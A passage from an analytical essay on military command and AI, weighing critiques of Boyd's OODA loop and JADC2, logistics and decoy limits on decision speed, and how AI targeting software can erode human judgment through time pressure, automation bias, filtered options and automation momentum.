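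Storr's other objection, that one cannot safely generalize from fighter design to the command of large formations, is harder to answer. Pietrucha describes the duel that the loop first fitted: two identical fighters with the same weapons, starting level, flown by pilots from the same air force in a small area of sky. At larger scales, the loop becomes a network of loops joined by radios and staffs, and any of those links can fail. The two sides also want different things and need different information, so Pietrucha asks what "superior decision speed", a 2015 Air Force slogan, is supposed to be superior to. A commander carrying out a preplanned operation may have a very tight loop because the main decisions have already been made, but such a loop is usually not very flexible. Decisions made under the Pentagon's pre-approved authorities would probably also be fast but inflexible.

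Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, accept part of this. They are retired Marine officers who consider themselves maneuverists, and they value Boyd's emphasis on relative tempo rather than speed alone. They argue that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on finding the right problem, and that many parties, including allies and civilian agencies, make it together. They would replace observing with "discovery", a more active search that includes learning what drives the adversary, and orienting with "design", in which planners frame the problem and test several approaches to it. They also add an explicit judgment of risk, which they say Boyd left out. These are fairly large changes to a theory that is said to apply at every level of war.

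The economist and defense analyst James Hasik attacks Boyd's use of science. *Organic Design* draws on the mathematician Kurt Gödel, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics to argue that nobody can determine the nature of a system from inside it. Critics have called this pseudoscience and argument by analogy, and they seem to be right, since Gödel's proof concerns formal systems of arithmetic, not military headquarters. Boyd's practical advice holds without the science, however, because staffs who spend their day talking to each other do lose sight of the enemy.

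Other critics attack his use of history. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson accuses Boyd of misreading the past and blames maneuver warfare for American disasters in Iraq and Afghanistan. Greenwood and Hoffman call such criticism "facile and hyperbolic", though they concede that Boyd was not a professional historian and that his choice of cases shows some bias. Brown and Osinga say that he cherry-picked history to support patterns he had already seen in air combat. They defend him mainly on the grounds that most American officers in the 1970s had not read Sun Tzu and that an armed force that had just lost in Vietnam needed new ideas. This defense explains why Boyd was useful to those officers but does not show that he was correct.

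Boyd's dependence on German officers is a particular worry. He quotes General Günther Blumentritt, writing in 1947, as saying that each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage. Defeated generals have an obvious motive to remember their methods as brilliant and blame the defeat on something else. Boyd also saw the 1945 Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria as moving inside an enemy's loop, but this example has a similar problem. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, the Japanese were badly mistaken about what they faced, and this paralyzed their decisions. But they were also short of fuel, ammunition and training, and had mostly light tanks, so they might have lost to a slow opponent too.

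### Whether software can orient

If orientation is the most important step, the question for JADC2 is whether AI can do it. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that it cannot. He grants that automation helps where information is good and judgments are fairly predictable. In war, however, information is poor, opponents react, and some situations appear in no data set. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but in his view it cannot supply the understanding of context, intent and ethics that turns observations into something a commander can use. He expects AI to make human involvement more important.

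Johnson also doubts that anyone can keep AI to minor tactical jobs. Machines are usually assigned prediction and people judgment, but he thinks the line between the two will blur in practice. Boyd's diagram helps explain why, since software that selects which of a thousand reports a commander sees has already done part of the orienting. The commander may still make every decision, but based on readings of events that the software selected.

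Johnson wrote in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and his "cannot" now looks too strong. Language models can take in a report of a kind they have not seen before, offer several readings of it and argue against each one. Maven's users already ask such models for courses of action. Because the models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, they even have something like the cultural tradition on Boyd's list. Trials, rather than arguments about the nature of machine learning, will have to show whether they orient well enough in a real war, against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

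Boyd's own account suggests two other problems, which could arise even with good software. The first is a loss of independence. Gavish caught the false picture at his brigadier's headquarters because he had another way of hearing the battle. If every headquarters looks at the same map, sorted by the same models, they will agree quickly, but they may all make the same mistake. Boyd wanted commanders and subordinates to build a shared orientation from shared experience, with people of different skills checking one another.

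The other problem is trust. Boyd's fast force needs few messages because its members can guess what the others will do. A staff officer who has trained with a brigade for a year can guess that its commander will hold the bridge whatever the order says. A model with the brigade's records may also predict this correctly. But the commander has to know what the model predicts and be willing to rely on it, and both take time. Faster software will not shorten that time much, but regular exercises with the software might.

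### How much support Boyd gives

Boyd believed in speed, though his admirers sometimes play this down. He wrote of quick observations, quick decisions and quick kills, and his requirements for air combat include fast-scanning sensors and high-speed weapons. Where two sides are in direct contact and each must answer the other's moves, his ideas support the Pentagon's aim of deciding faster than the adversary. They also support mission command, which lets a junior leader act without waiting for headquarters. JADC2's strategy is close to his thinking in that respect.

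Boyd does not support gaining speed by cutting the time for orientation, or the belief that one well-informed network will produce good decisions. *Organic Design* is largely an argument against that belief. He also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion on one's own side. An officer who cites Boyd to argue that the faster cycle wins is relying on a diagram Boyd did not draw.

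Boyd's support would not settle much in any case. He tested the loop against cases he had chosen himself, and nobody has shown that it predicts who wins. The loop still fits duels best, and a missile crew with seconds to fire is closer to a duel than a theater headquarters is. A staff that halves its planning time in an exercise has measured only its own speed. Boyd would also have wanted to know what the opposing commander believed by then and how wrong those beliefs were.

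## The case that speed does not reliably bring advantage

The simplest objection to treating speed as an advantage in itself is that planning is only one step in a longer process, so a staff that halves its planning time may still be held up by another step. Skeptics mostly accept that a faster headquarters will catch more mobile missile launchers, but they doubt that much of war resembles a hunt for launchers. Some also think the push for speed gives an enemy new weaknesses to attack.

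### When deciding is not the slowest step

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) support the military use of AI. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they look for the "pacing" process in an operation, the one that takes longest. They warn that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which now uses Maven to choose artillery targets much faster than before, will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply also speeds up. Supply staffs still arrange deliveries by voice, email and chat, using stock reports with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

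Suppose an artillery brigade starts the month with 600 shells in reserve and receives 200 more each day. If it fires 200 a day, it fires 6,000 in 30 days and keeps its reserve. If software lets it find and approve enough targets to fire 600 shells a day, it uses up the reserve within two days, and deliveries then limit it to 200 a day. It fires 6,600 shells that month, so tripling the pace of decisions adds only 10 percent. The early shells may still matter a great deal if the enemy is attacking that week, and a brigade with more targets than shells can choose the better ones.

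Air power has a similar problem. The US military takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of planned air missions. Choosing the targets takes 24 of those hours. Matching them with weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers takes 30, and starts 12 hours after work on the targets does. If software chose the targets in one hour instead of 24, the whole process would be only 11 hours shorter, because the matching would start 11 hours sooner but still take 30. By one eyewitness account, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent.

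Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would also use AI on the slow steps. Companies such as FedEx and Amazon already reschedule thousands of deliveries when an urgent package arrives, and assigning bombs to aircraft is mathematically much the same task. The main obstacle is data. For example, a planner may have to call a squadron to learn whether two available pilots are qualified to fire a certain missile. Their proposal is a good answer where staff work is the bottleneck.

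Faster decisions don't help when the weapons have run out. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate that American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the 39-day campaign against Iran, or 45 to 61 percent of the pre-war stock. They also fired about a third of their Tomahawk cruise missiles. Restocking could take until 2030 or 2031, according to Noury's *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* (2026). In July 2026, President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

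The shortage is uneven, however. Analysts told ABC News that the United States could still fight a full-scale war with Iran (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026). *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) found in November that some stocks were in good shape while a few were critically short. Software could stretch the scarce weapons by matching cheap interceptors to cheap drones, but that gain would come more from choosing the right weapon than from choosing quickly.

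Permission can also be the slowest step. A strike near a border may have to wait for a lawyer, an ally or a president, and identifying targets faster only makes the queue longer. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) proposes that commanders grant authority in advance so that NATO could strike hundreds of targets a day. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who now works for the software company Oracle. Granting authority early removes the wait but, like the Pentagon's pre-approved authorities, depends on foresight.

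### Cheap predictions, scarce judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay give a more general reason why faster machines may not produce faster decisions. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. Similarly, machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases demand for the data and judgment that people use with predictions. An earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), defines prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, and judgment as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

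In the launcher hunt, the decision to fire depends on more than the probability that the target is a launcher. If hitting a launcher has value *V* and mistakenly hitting something else does harm *C*, a commander who wants to do more good than harm should fire when that probability exceeds *C*/(*V* + *C*). Suppose the software estimates the probability at 80 percent in two places. On an empty road, where the harm of a mistake might be a quarter of the value of a hit, the threshold is 20 percent and the commander should fire. Beside a crowded market, where the harm might be nine times the value, the threshold is 90 percent and the commander should wait. A faster estimate would not help anyone decide what *V* and *C* should be.

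Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a machine picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

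In "Prediction and Judgment", Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay think that military operations most often involve poor data and difficult judgments. They therefore expect AI to create more decisions for people to make and to give more people a chance to object. Many of these decisions would fall to junior soldiers, who would have to weigh the politics of a strike as well as its tactics. Automating one part of a decision could then make the whole decision take longer.

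The best reply is that people can make some judgments once and apply them many times. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this when the conditions for an action can be defined precisely. For example, a ship's captain can decide in the morning to shoot down anything that flies at the ship faster than a certain speed. The disagreement is about how much of war allows such advance judgments. They probably work more often in air defense than in targeting in a city.

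Some of their account is also out of date, as Johnson's is, because they describe AI only as a tool for statistical prediction. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, joked that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". Less than three years later, American commanders were crediting AI tools with speeding up their campaign against Iran. Lindsay's other point has held up better. Commercial AI learns from plentiful data under stable rules, while wars are rare and the enemy is trying to break the rules. A long war produces a lot of data, but that data may not fit the next war well.

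### Trading accuracy for speed

A headquarters can also get faster by checking less. In the launcher example, a headquarters that takes 14 minutes finds 39 percent of launchers still in place, and one that takes 20 seconds finds 98 percent. Suppose the slow one identifies its targets correctly 95 percent of the time, and the fast one, because it skips some checks, does so 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 strikes, the slow headquarters hits 37 launchers and the fast one hits 78. But the fast one also aims 20 strikes at things that were never launchers, compared with 5 for the slow one.

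The fast headquarters scores 41 more hits than the slow one but makes 15 more mistakes. It does better overall only if a mistaken strike does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a hit does good. Against fixed targets, such as bridges, speed brings no benefit, because the slow headquarters hits 95 out of 100 and the fast one hits 80 and still makes 15 more mistakes. If the launchers stayed 80 minutes on average instead of 15, the two headquarters would hit about the same number. With longer stays, the slow one would hit more, so it would do better even if mistakes did no harm.

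A commander can also choose an intermediate speed. If two minutes were enough for the checks that restore 95 percent accuracy, a headquarters that took two minutes would hit 83 launchers and make 5 mistakes, better on both counts than the 20-second headquarters. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated air power center in Germany, argued more generally that quicker decisions are not necessarily better. He wrote that a force should act when its advantage over the enemy is greatest, which may not be the earliest moment it can.

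Advocates can argue that a commander gives up nothing by using good software, because it may be both faster and more accurate than a tired analyst. That is possible, and likely for some tasks, but sensor-to-shooter time is not evidence for it because it measures only speed.

### Opponents who wait or deceive

These calculations all assume that the enemy puts launchers on the road. In *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, argues that China is steadily gaining territory and influence through actions short of war, and that the Pentagon cannot count on the Chinese military to present targets. A system for striking quickly is of little use against a coast guard that pushes another country's fishing boats out of disputed waters.

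Clark wants American commanders to decide faster and better than Chinese ones. He thinks they will do so by having more options, which would also give Chinese commanders more possibilities to prepare for. He wants software to show how each move affects the options that remain, which he considers more important than connecting every sensor to every shooter.

An enemy that does fight can try to outlast a faster opponent, as the Taliban did, or mislead it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a savvy adversary will "change the problem". It could adopt tactics the software was not trained on, corrupt the data, or put its weapons where a strike would cause an outcry. Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) also lists corrupted data and spoofing among the reasons AI will not end strategic surprise.

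When an enemy uses decoys, deciding quickly can waste missiles. Suppose an enemy puts out four dummy launchers for every real one, and a quick look rejects half of the dummies. Two of every three missiles then go to dummies. A slower look that rejects nine in ten dummies would cut the missiles used per real launcher from three to about 1.4. For a force short of missiles, that saving might be worth letting some real launchers escape.

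Speed can still help. An invasion fleet cannot wait indefinitely once it has sailed, and decoys take money, crews and practice. Software that compares radar, heat and radio signals is also harder to fool than a single camera. But no commander can know beforehand how well an enemy's deception will work, and a headquarters that has removed its checks to go faster has fewer chances to notice it.

### Networks that fail and networks that work

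In May 2022, about two months after the Pentagon published its JADC2 strategy summary, Smith and Atwell (2022) said in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that there was little evidence JADC2 could meet its goals or that its technology would survive combat. Maggie Smith was an Army cyber officer, and Jason Atwell was an intelligence analyst at the security firm Mandiant. Pentagon officials had compared JADC2 to Uber because it would match targets with weapons as Uber matches riders with drivers. Smith and Atwell asked what would happen if users lost their connection, as when a phone has no signal.

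Smith and Atwell's main example came from Ukraine. As Russian forces prepared to invade in February 2022, hackers disabled the ground modems of a satellite network run by the company Viasat, which parts of Ukraine's defense establishment used. The hackers probably sent the modems a corrupted update from a central point. A senior Ukrainian official called it "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of [the] war". Smith and Atwell concluded that separate systems may be safer than one connected system, because an attacker who gets into one of the separate systems does not get into all of them.

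*Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024), an article by an Army captain, lists five steps that an enemy could attack: sensing, communicating, processing, deciding and acting. A tank does all five inside one armored hull. JADC2 would spread them across ships, aircraft and satellites, so that one platform could find a target and a better-placed one could strike it. If each step works nine times in ten, the chain works 59 percent of the time.

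Supporters have a strong answer to this, which they call the kill web. A speaker in *Winning the Kill Chain Competition* (2023), the transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel, argued that a network with several paths can carry on after losing some of its links. With two independent ways to do each step, the chain in the example works 95 percent of the time. But if both ways run on the same modems or software, one bad update can stop both.

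Smith and Atwell also worried that when the network works well, generals who can see every squad may start giving orders to squads. Subordinates may then rush decisions to avoid looking slow, or wait for approval from several levels of command. McGiffin expects JADC2 to strain mission command. Commanders delegated in the past partly because they were too far away to see what was happening, and if software lets them see, they can decide faster without delegating. He thinks the military will have to modify mission command to make full use of JADC2.

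When the network works, decisions tend to move up to headquarters, so junior leaders have little recent practice when it fails and they have to decide for themselves. Regular exercises with the network switched off would help. Senior officers who listen in are not always a nuisance, as the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish showed in the 1967 war.

### More to look at, longer to decide

More information can also slow down the person who receives it. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Perez, an Army sergeant first class, describes a platoon leader whose drone feed shows an empty tree line while the map from headquarters marks the same trees as a likely enemy position. Both sources show high confidence, and the leader hesitates. Perez calls this "cognitive fratricide". Three sources form three pairs that might disagree, and eight form 28. At ten seconds a pair, checking them all takes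 half a minute with three sources and almost five minutes with eight.

The extra sources may not improve the decision. The psychologist Paul Slovic had experienced horse-race handicappers predict the results of 40 past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts of their own choosing. With more facts, they grew more confident but, on average, no more accurate. Predicting races differs from leading a platoon, but the result suggests that people may take in much more information than they can use.

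Perez adds that a leader who knows the battalion is watching starts to ask how a decision will look and waits for confirmation, even if nobody calls. An enemy can then slow the leader down without breaking the network, because a little jamming or deception adds enough doubt. These claims are plausible, but Perez supports them with imagined scenes and does not measure how long watched leaders take to decide.

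The filtering software that advocates favor could make the 28 comparisons and show the platoon leader one picture, though it would hide the sources that disagreed. Perez calls connection between units essential, and he wants trainers to reward a timely decision that is roughly right over a perfect one that comes late. But he would send less information to the front line and train leaders with their screens off.

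### Battles and wars

A force can win its battles and still lose the war. Smith and Atwell quote the historian Cathal Nolan, who wrote that victory in battle "rarely determines the outcome of war", and they fear that JADC2 will encourage commanders to fight battles with no clear strategic purpose. Cavanaugh, an Army lieutenant colonel, had made a similar argument a year earlier in *The Weakness of OODA* (2021), noting that dictators can usually move first because they don't have to persuade anyone. If speed decided such contests, North Korea would get whatever it wanted. It does not, though it might well have got less if it had been slower.

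In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) uses the bargaining model of war to explain how a military gain can fail to become a political one. In this model, two states dispute something such as territory. Both would suffer losses by fighting, so if they agree on who would win, there should always be some division that both prefer to war.

Suppose two evenly matched sides dispute a territory, and war would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. Side A should accept any deal that gives it at least 40 percent, and side B should concede up to 60 percent, so many deals would suit both. If faster command raises A's chance of winning to 75 percent, and B knows it, A can demand more and get it without fighting. But if A has kept its new speed secret, B still offers at most 60 percent while A now wants at least 65 percent. No deal suits both, so they fight a war that neither would have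 chosen if B had known about A's speed.

The example assumes that both sides are rational, and real governments often are not. Still, it points to a problem with the Hudson Institute's argument that fast, unpredictable combinations of forces would deter China. Uncertainty about how the United States would fight may deter Chinese planners, but it makes war more likely if it leads them to underestimate American strength. The Pentagon would have to show enough of its speed to be believed without showing China how to counter it.

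Advocates of speed can fairly say that losing battles does not win wars either. A defender who fails to stop an invasion in its first week may not get a second chance, and speed could matter a great deal in that week. Cavanaugh accepts that Boyd's loop is useful in tactics, and Lindsay writes that better tactics "do not necessarily improve strategy", which leaves open that they sometimes do.

### What the advocates concede

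Many supporters of faster command accept parts of this case. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an airpower think tank, says the Air Force's kill chains need speed, scale (the number of kill chains the force can run), scope (the range and area they cover) and the ability to survive attack. It also says that China has developed ways to degrade or defeat every step of American kill chains. The Hudson Institute analysts describe JADC2 in practice as choosing important operational problems and connecting the right sensors and decision aids for them. This is more modest than connecting every sensor to every shooter, and quite close to what Clark wants. Even Hart, who wants targeting at machine speed, would balance central control with local execution and train leaders and lawyers in what automation does at scale.

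Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see the software work quickly may cut the people and time that difficult judgments still need. They also say speeding up a process rarely improves an operation much unless the military changes who decides and who checks.

Few of these advocates accept that slowing down is safer. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from the National Defense University, argue in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that advantage depends on accuracy and timing as well as speed. (This John Murray is a research intern, not the Army general.) They add that a staff that slows down on purpose may decide after the chance to act has passed. The skeptics say much less about that risk. It is easy to calculate in the launcher example because the average stay is known to be 15 minutes, but a real headquarters would have to use its judgment to guess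 how long it had.

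## The case that speed squeezes out human judgment

Someone who accepts that faster forces win battles may still object to JADC2 if the speed leaves commanders with little to do except approve the software's recommendations. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

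*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses an invented example to show how speed could squeeze out judgment. An intelligence officer on a destroyer sees a recommendation to strike a fast attack boat, which the software has identified with 94 percent confidence. She has time to read the number but not to ask what else the target might be, or whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat really came from it. She approves, and the system logs her approval, so the record shows a human decision.

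*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful involvement as being able to understand, allow, challenge or override what the software produces. The officer had the formal power to override it, but she understood too little to have grounds for doing so.

Four things can take human judgment out of a decision: too little time to review each recommendation, too much trust in the machine, software that removes options before anyone sees them, and authority that commanders grant before they know the facts. They need different remedies, so fixing one may not fix the others.

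### Less time for each recommendation

If ten officers spend eight hours approving targets, they have 4,800 minutes between them. That allows five minutes per target if the software recommends 960 targets, but only one minute if it recommends 4,800. Giving each of the 4,800 targets five minutes would take 50 officers. If the number of officers stays the same, each additional recommendation leaves less time for the others, even if nobody decides to be less careful.

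These numbers are plausible. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya of the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, gives a figure of 5,000 a day since Maven gained large language models. The figure comes from officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the military. It is probably the system's capacity rather than its usual daily total, since Central Command had reported 7,800 targets struck after about four weeks of the war, or fewer than 300 a day (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). None of these accounts gives the number of people approving targets, so readers can't calculate the time spent on each target.

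The Army wants even faster decisions. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a goal of helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision. A targeting cell of 20 soldiers, the size used in the Army's exercises, could share the work and give each soldier 72 seconds per decision. Many of these decisions would presumably be about things like which gun should fire, rather than whether to strike.

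Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. If 4,000 of the 4,800 recommendations are routine and get half a minute each, the other 800 can have three and a half minutes each. This approach fits the suggestion by Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, to treat judgment as a finite resource. But someone has to sort the routine cases from the hard ones. If the software does it, a hard case it mislabels as routine gets only half a minute of review.

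Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. The figure rests partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. In less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a basic picture of the road, and they gain little from having more than seven. Other research found that position data arriving ten seconds late made combat identification much less effective, so waiting has drawbacks too. The rule would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it when they had to. The group admits that a five-second wait would put US forces at a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian force that fired at machine speed.

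If a rule required at least five seconds of review per target, that may be enough time to notice that the boat on the screen is a ferry. The rule would hardly help the officer on the destroyer, because five seconds isn't enough to find out where a radio signal came from. It also wouldn't do much to limit volume, since one person could still approve 720 targets an hour.

### Trusting the machine too much

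A reviewer with plenty of time can still give the machine's answer too much weight. Software that is right nine times in ten deserves a good deal of trust. Trusting it becomes automation bias only when the reviewer continues to do so despite good evidence against its answer.

Wood and Rebera describe a security service whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviewer checks the video and sees no weapon. If the software is right about 90 percent of the people it flags, and a clear view with no weapon is ten times as likely for a harmless person as for a threat, the video lowers the chance that this person is a threat from 90 percent to about 47 percent. A reviewer with automation bias watches the same video and still acts as if the chance were 90 percent.

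Americans for Responsible Innovation says automation bias gets stronger when people have less time to decide. This is plausible, because checking a machine's recommendation takes longer than accepting it. But there is little behavioral research on automation bias in military settings, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares future officers at West Point with members of the public.

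Human judgment can be lost even when the software's output is correct. Software may correctly identify a man as an enemy fighter but miss a good reason to hold fire, such as when he is carrying a wounded child to a hospital. Wood and Rebera argue that nobody could train a targeting system on every such reason. A reviewer whose job is only to confirm the identification may never consider whether the strike is a good idea. Wood and Rebera also argue that AI systems can't have this kind of practical judgment at all. That claim looks too strong, for the same reason as Johnson's claim that AI systems can't orient.

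### Options that never appear

Automation bias concerns options that a person can see. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, worries more about options that nobody sees. The "triage trap" is a way of working in which AI determines which options reach a commander.

Suppose sensors detect two enemy trucks. An aircraft could hit one, parked beside a row of houses, in six minutes, and the other, on an empty road, in nine. A commander with automation bias sees both and picks the one beside the houses because the software ranked it first. A commander in the triage trap sees only the truck beside the houses, and can either approve the strike or let the target go. Telling this commander to be more skeptical would not help much, because examining that truck more closely would not reveal the other. Talbert therefore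 wants military doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations and its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a similar point about decision-support software in general. The institute argues that policymakers have paid it little attention because they assume that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact. The Royal Australian Air Force already has a lesson on how AI can narrow a commander's choices. Commanders may not notice this narrowing. According to Hvylya, Joe O'Callaghan, who directs AI work at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that some of them deny relying on AI, "but when you ask them what they're looking at on screen, it's the AI".

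Talbert has little direct evidence that the trap has caused a defeat or a death. The reports about Israel's Lavender system are contested, and by Talbert's own account the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could see the evidence they discounted. The best example comes from a training exercise in which Talbert played on the enemy side. That side's AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a man slipped out of a side exit with his head down, in a simple disguise. The software didn't recognize him, so it ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested he had left. The analyst rewound the footage by hand and noticed his uneven walk.

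Staffs were choosing what generals see long before AI, but a general can ask a staff officer why a briefing omitted a report. Two officers will also probably omit different things, while every copy of a program tends to omit the same ones. An enemy who learns what the program filters out can use that against every headquarters that runs it. Unlike a staff, software can keep a complete list of what it set aside, though the list helps only if someone has time to read it.

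### Judgment before the facts

The Department of Defense wants commanders to grant authority in advance more often. This spares them a rushed decision, but it means they decide without knowing the facts of the particular case. White (2026), of the Army War College, describes a version that relies on prediction software. The commander sets a confidence threshold, and when a prediction passes it, the system acts without a further human decision. White would set the threshold near certainty in an unclear crisis and lower it for defense against fast attacks.

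Suppose a commander lets the system act on any score of at least 95 percent, and the scores are accurate. No more than about one action in 20 will be a mistake, and accepting that risk may be sound, even though the commander doesn't know which actions will be mistakes. But the scores come from past data. If the enemy introduces a new kind of decoy, a score of 95 percent might be right only half the time, and the system would keep acting on it until somebody noticed. Similarly, a sensible rule allowing strikes on trucks that use a certain road after dark could become terrible within days if families start fleeing along that road.

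Annett and Giordano argue that as machines take on more, human judgment moves into the design of the system and the policy for using it, and people lose the chance to deliberate at the moment of action. They still see value in judgment made in advance, since their definition of meaningful involvement includes control through design. A commander can set the rules when rested, with a lawyer present and time to think of awkward cases. The commander can also limit the damage from surprises by making each rule expire after a day or apply only to a small area.

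### Momentum

These pressures reinforce one another, particularly when one program handles the whole process. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand from one system to the next. The hand-offs were slow and could introduce copying errors, but each also put the target in front of someone new. If eight people each had a one-in-ten chance of noticing a mistake, at least one of them would notice it 57 percent of the time. To do as well, a single approver would have to be nearly six times as likely to notice it as any one of the eight.

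By the time the approver sees a target, the software may already have found it, matched it with an aircraft and compared the fuel. Talbert describes a strike team with minutes of fuel left when the AI highlights a single building. Refusing the strike means interrupting the process, giving a reason and perhaps wasting the flight. A 2026 paper shared through NATO's lessons-learned center uses the phrase "automation momentum", which fits this pressure. An officer who doubts the machine may still approve the strike because everyone else seems to have agreed already. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations center.

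Annett and Giordano argue that friction, the delays and obstacles that slow any military operation, used to force people to pause and reflect. Commanders usually want less friction, but when AI removes the delays, it also removes that time for reflection.

### Putting friction back

Talbert would deliberately restore some friction. One safeguard is to have someone other than the person who found the target with AI authorize the strike. American forces mostly work this way already when they attack targets that appear at short notice. Talbert acknowledges that this takes more people and adds delay. A small unit may have nobody to spare, so Talbert would let it use a short break or a second check instead. A separate approver can catch a bad target but can't recover an option that was already dropped, unless that person sees more than the finder did.

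Talbert would also hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, so that the analyst doesn't rely on the score to reach it. Talbert accepts that this has drawbacks but expects little delay if commanders use it selectively. One drawback is that reviewers couldn't use the scores to pick out cases that need a longer look. The analyst would also still see the recommendation, which may be just as persuasive as the score. A stricter version would show the evidence before the recommendation.

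As a third safeguard, the decision-maker would state in one sentence why this target qualifies at this moment before authorizing a strike, and would hold off if no plain reason came to mind. If each target gets one minute, a 15-second sentence would take a quarter of the time. The safeguard works only if senior officers treat it as a duty. Otherwise people will write the same sentence every time or have a language model write it for them.

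Talbert thinks all three may be impractical in small units or in defenses that last seconds, and expects people under pressure to find ways around them. All three would apply mainly to planned strikes that could escalate a war or raise serious legal questions. That leaves out many cases in between, including the mobile missile launcher that stays in place for 15 minutes on average. Adding a minute of checking to a two-minute process would cut the share of launchers caught from 88 percent to 82 percent. The extra minute might be worthwhile near a town but foolish in a desert.

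Safeguards will not survive if officers get promoted for speed alone. Talbert complains that every current measure rewards momentum rather than deliberation. White suggests random audits in which staff must reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-produced plan. Annett and Giordano want decision logs that outsiders can audit, and compulsory human checkpoints where a conflict might escalate. A headquarters could also slip a few false targets into the queue and count how many the reviewers approve, which would measure their judgment much more directly than a log of their clicks.

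### Slow decisions go wrong too

Defenders of the software reply that the careful staff it supposedly replaces never existed. Manson told Bateman that in the early days of Project Maven, five people could watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. Options were lost then too, because nobody had looked at them. One satellite company told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

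Software can draw attention to what people overlook. In Somalia, an early Maven algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, according to *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Manson (Hendrix, 2026). At first, the algorithms had picked up everything and their labels had flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using them. The algorithms became useful only after the project sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust how the software displayed what it found.

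Annett and Giordano accept that automation can reduce some human errors and relieve overloaded staff. Admiral Cooper went further, saying that humans "will always make final decisions" while AI turns hours or days of work into seconds. CSET, the Georgetown center that published *Beyond Targeting*, quotes Cooper and expects the gains in ammunition supply and air planning to come without loss of quality or human judgment. This expectation is more plausible for those two jobs than for choosing targets.

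Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" people would spend the time they save on harder questions, such as those about the laws of war. In *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, Army officers Shackelford and Lilly (2026) are doubtful. They agree that AI can find patterns people miss, and they credit new command software with helping the 4th Infantry Division's artillery find and hit targets faster. But they say command posts already have more information than they can absorb, and that unsorted recommendations could make this worse. They want commanders to treat the software's "optimal" answer as a starting point.

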